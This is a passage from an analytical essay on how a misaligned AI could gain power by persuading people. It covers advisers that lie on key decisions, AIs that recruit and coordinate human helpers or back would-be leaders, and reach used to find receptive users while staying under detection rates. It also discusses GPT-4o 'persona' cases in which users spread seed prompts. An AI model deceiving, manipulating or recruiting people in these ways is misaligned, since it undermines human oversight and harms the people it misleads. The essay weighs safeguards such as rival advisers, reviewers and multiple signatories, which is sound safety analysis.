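Trusting a good adviser is a sensible general policy, but that doesn't mean people should trust it on every decision. Suppose one claim in a thousand is false and checking a claim takes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if believing a false claim would do more harm than losing a thousand hours of work. By that standard, most routine advice isn't worth checking, but a claim that a close colleague is a traitor may be. A misaligned adviser would also lie only about the decisions most important to its goals, so its average error rate would understate the risk on those decisions.

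The check has to use evidence the AI doesn't control. Reading another report would not help the politician in the story, but talking to the adviser might. The essay replies that the politician would hear this as one argument against many, and that people who stop to check will fall behind rivals who don't. The second point is more serious because it applies even to officials who know they should check.

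One commenter on the essay compared the AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their field or have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much, but this hasn't been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to be a similar problem unless events moved too fast for decision-makers to follow, even with help from advisers who disagreed. The essay's author replied that human advisers could rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still did most of the thinking.

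The author and the commenter ended up with fairly similar views. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on questions of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That seems right, since the AI's influence would come mainly from its access and past usefulness. When asked which single false belief would be catastrophic, the author didn't have a particular one in mind and expected the harm to come from many decisions added together.

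Another comment describes a British case in which nobody was trying to persuade anyone. A police force banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because of an earlier visit by their team, which AI had invented. Outside scrutiny exposed the error and the police chief resigned, but only after the police had acted on the false information.

A rival AI might have caught the mistake sooner. The essay recommends using AIs with conflicting goals to expose each other's lies, and keeping large shared memories out of government so that copies of one AI can't coordinate. It also notes that this could fail if the second AI doesn't see the relevant documents or colludes with the first, or if the official responds to a disagreement by trusting neither or picking a favourite. Rival advisers therefore help most when someone can check the original evidence to see which is right.

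### A few helpers and an intermediary they trust

In another argument, people who discuss AI risk online imagine a less capable AI that is likeable and only slightly better than people at persuasion. Several talented people become attached to it. One improves its software, another wins over a politician who normally avoids computers, and a third works to discredit its critics. They might never have cooperated otherwise, but the AI can bring them together because each of them trusts it.

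In a more ambitious version, the AI backs several would-be political leaders and drops those who fail. The argument is that human leaders have taken over countries with the help of followers, so an AI could take over a country through a human leader.

Sceptics reply that other people notice bids for power and resist them, and many of those people would have AI too. Most would-be dictators fail, and one who succeeded with an AI's help might keep the power instead of handing it to the AI. An AI that couldn't run an economy without people would also still need their cooperation. The response to this last point is that the AI would get its helpers to build robots until it no longer needed them. But persuasion would then be only the first step, and the plan would still need the factories that persuasion was supposed to avoid.

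A larger group is also harder to keep quiet. If each helper has a 10% chance of telling someone, a group of five has a 59% chance of staying secret (0.9⁵), and a group of 20 has a 12% chance. The AI also has to introduce the helpers to one another. A consumer chatbot whose copies work in separate accounts normally can't do that, but an agent with a shared workspace inside a company could.

### Reach as a way of searching

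A large audience could supply the helpers, because it will include some very unusual people. If one user in a million were ready to work for an AI, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1,200 of them. An AI that relied on this would use its reach to search for those few people and would not need to persuade the rest.

The AI would still have to recognise the receptive people. Suppose it could do this from a conversation, spotting 99% of them and wrongly picking out only 0.1% of everyone else. It would find about 1,190 of the 1,200, along with 1.2 million people who weren't receptive. If it approached everyone it picked out and one in a thousand of the unreceptive people reported it, the developer would get 1,200 reports, about one for each recruit. At the rate of one in 100,000 used earlier for a political slant, it would get 12 reports. The higher rate seems more plausible here,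 since a request to help an AI in secret is much more memorable than a slanted answer about rent control.

Most of the 1,200 would also hold jobs that don't matter to the AI's plan. If one user in 100,000 holds a job that does, ChatGPT has 12,000 such users. If each of *N* people is independently receptive with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is receptive is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| People in a useful position | One in a million receptive | One in 1,000 receptive | One in 100 receptive |
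|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| 12,000 | 1.2% | More than 99.99% | More than 99.99% |

If one person in a million would help the AI, a group of 12,000 well-placed people probably includes nobody who would. The plan is realistic only if well-placed people are far more receptive, perhaps because they have worked with the AI for a year and found it reliable. But people who build AI systems may also be harder to persuade, because they know how the systems work.

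### Users who spread AI personas

In 2025, some people started working on behalf of characters they met in ChatGPT. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez describes hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts she examined by hand, mostly on Reddit. The pattern took off in early April, and the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. Users reported that their AI had "awakened" as a character with a name and mystical interests, often involving spirals.

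Many users then took up projects for the character. They published prompts, known as seeds, meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. They also saved descriptions of a character so that it could continue elsewhere, posted manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. Some moved the character to another company's model, often at the AI's suggestion, so it got a new channel without having to find one. When ordinary forums removed the posts, users set up their own.

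OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) follows Small, a 53-year-old who had been using ChatGPT to develop screenplays and wasn't looking for a spiritual guide. In the spring of 2025 it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". She thought this was insane, but the chatbot kept repeating and elaborating the story, and she said that "after a while it gets to feel real". Her account suggests that repetition can win over someone who was sceptical at first, though it is one person's recollection. The panel studies of political messages did not find this effect.

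Cases like hers also suggest how an AI could avoid the recognition problem. A chatbot can drift into such a story with many users, and the few who respond keep the conversation going, so nobody has to pick them out in advance. Lopez thought GPT-4o could produce such characters spontaneously, but in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed prompt and so was already looking for something of the kind.

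The counts are very weak evidence of how many people were affected. Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed, in reply to a comment, that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Another commenter thought more than a million was plausible if affected people were as unlikely to post online as everyone else. Lopez had checked only about half the forums on one list of such communities, and nobody had interviewed a sample of the users. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT at the time, 115 cases would be about one user in four million, 2,000 would be one in 250,000, and a million would be one in 500. The one-in-a-million figure used above is therefore not absurd, but these cases can't confirm it.

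Press coverage adds little to the count, because The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* and Gizmodo both draw on Lopez's post and on reporting by Rolling Stone. Both describe users finding each other on Reddit and Discord and spreading the beliefs together. So people can introduce users to each other, which separate copies of a chatbot can't do, although in these cases the users came together mainly to promote a belief.

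It is also unclear how much of this was persuasion by the AI. One commenter on Lopez's post argued that people who believe they have met a suffering mind will try to help it, and that this belief explains their behaviour better than any hidden power in the text. Lopez thought the AI had also encouraged an inflated sense of importance in many users. The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, though some users were successful software developers.

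Some of the characters wrote plans for replacing civilisation, which Lopez found silly. Users mostly helped them by posting, which takes little effort and gives an AI no authority. Many users recovered, most often after catching the AI in a blatant lie. Activity fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o, and the users who protested had no control over the servers.

The public cases may not be the important ones. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, borrows the biological principle that a parasite dependent on a long relationship with its host does better if the host stays healthy. It predicts that characters in private, lasting relationships will harm their users less than characters that get people to post widely. If so, a competent employee with a quiet attachment to an assistant would not appear in a count of Reddit accounts. This is an argument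 from analogy, and it gives no reason to think such employees are common.

### One approval among several

An AI with access to a few colleagues doesn't need to pay for advertising to reach them, and it leaves few conversations to analyse. An engineer might have 200 relevant conversations with an assistant in a year. Detecting a 5-point slant took about 1,600 answers in the earlier calculation, so no statistical test would find it here. But a reviewer can read all 200 conversations and compare the advice with what the engineer then did. An employer can pay reviewers to do this for its most sensitive jobs, provided it keeps the records and staff accept the loss of privacy.

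Organisations also protect themselves by requiring several people to agree. If an AI can persuade any one person with probability *p*, it can persuade all *k* people with probability *p*ᵏ, provided they judge independently. At 10% each, the AI succeeds one time in ten when a decision needs one signature and one time in a hundred when it needs two. But if both signatories ask the same assistant and get the same misleading summary, their judgements are no longer independent, and the second signature may add almost no protection. A committee whose members all rely on one AI could be nearly as vulnerable as Yudkowsky's lone gatekeeper.

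A few people's cooperation is more useful to a persuasive AI when others can't undo what those people do. Colleagues, courts or voters can overrule a minister who follows bad advice, and a company can dismiss an executive. To hold power through such people, an AI would have to keep their loyalty, and others would have to keep obeying them. An engineer who publishes a model's weights, however, needs to cooperate only once, because nobody can take the copies back.
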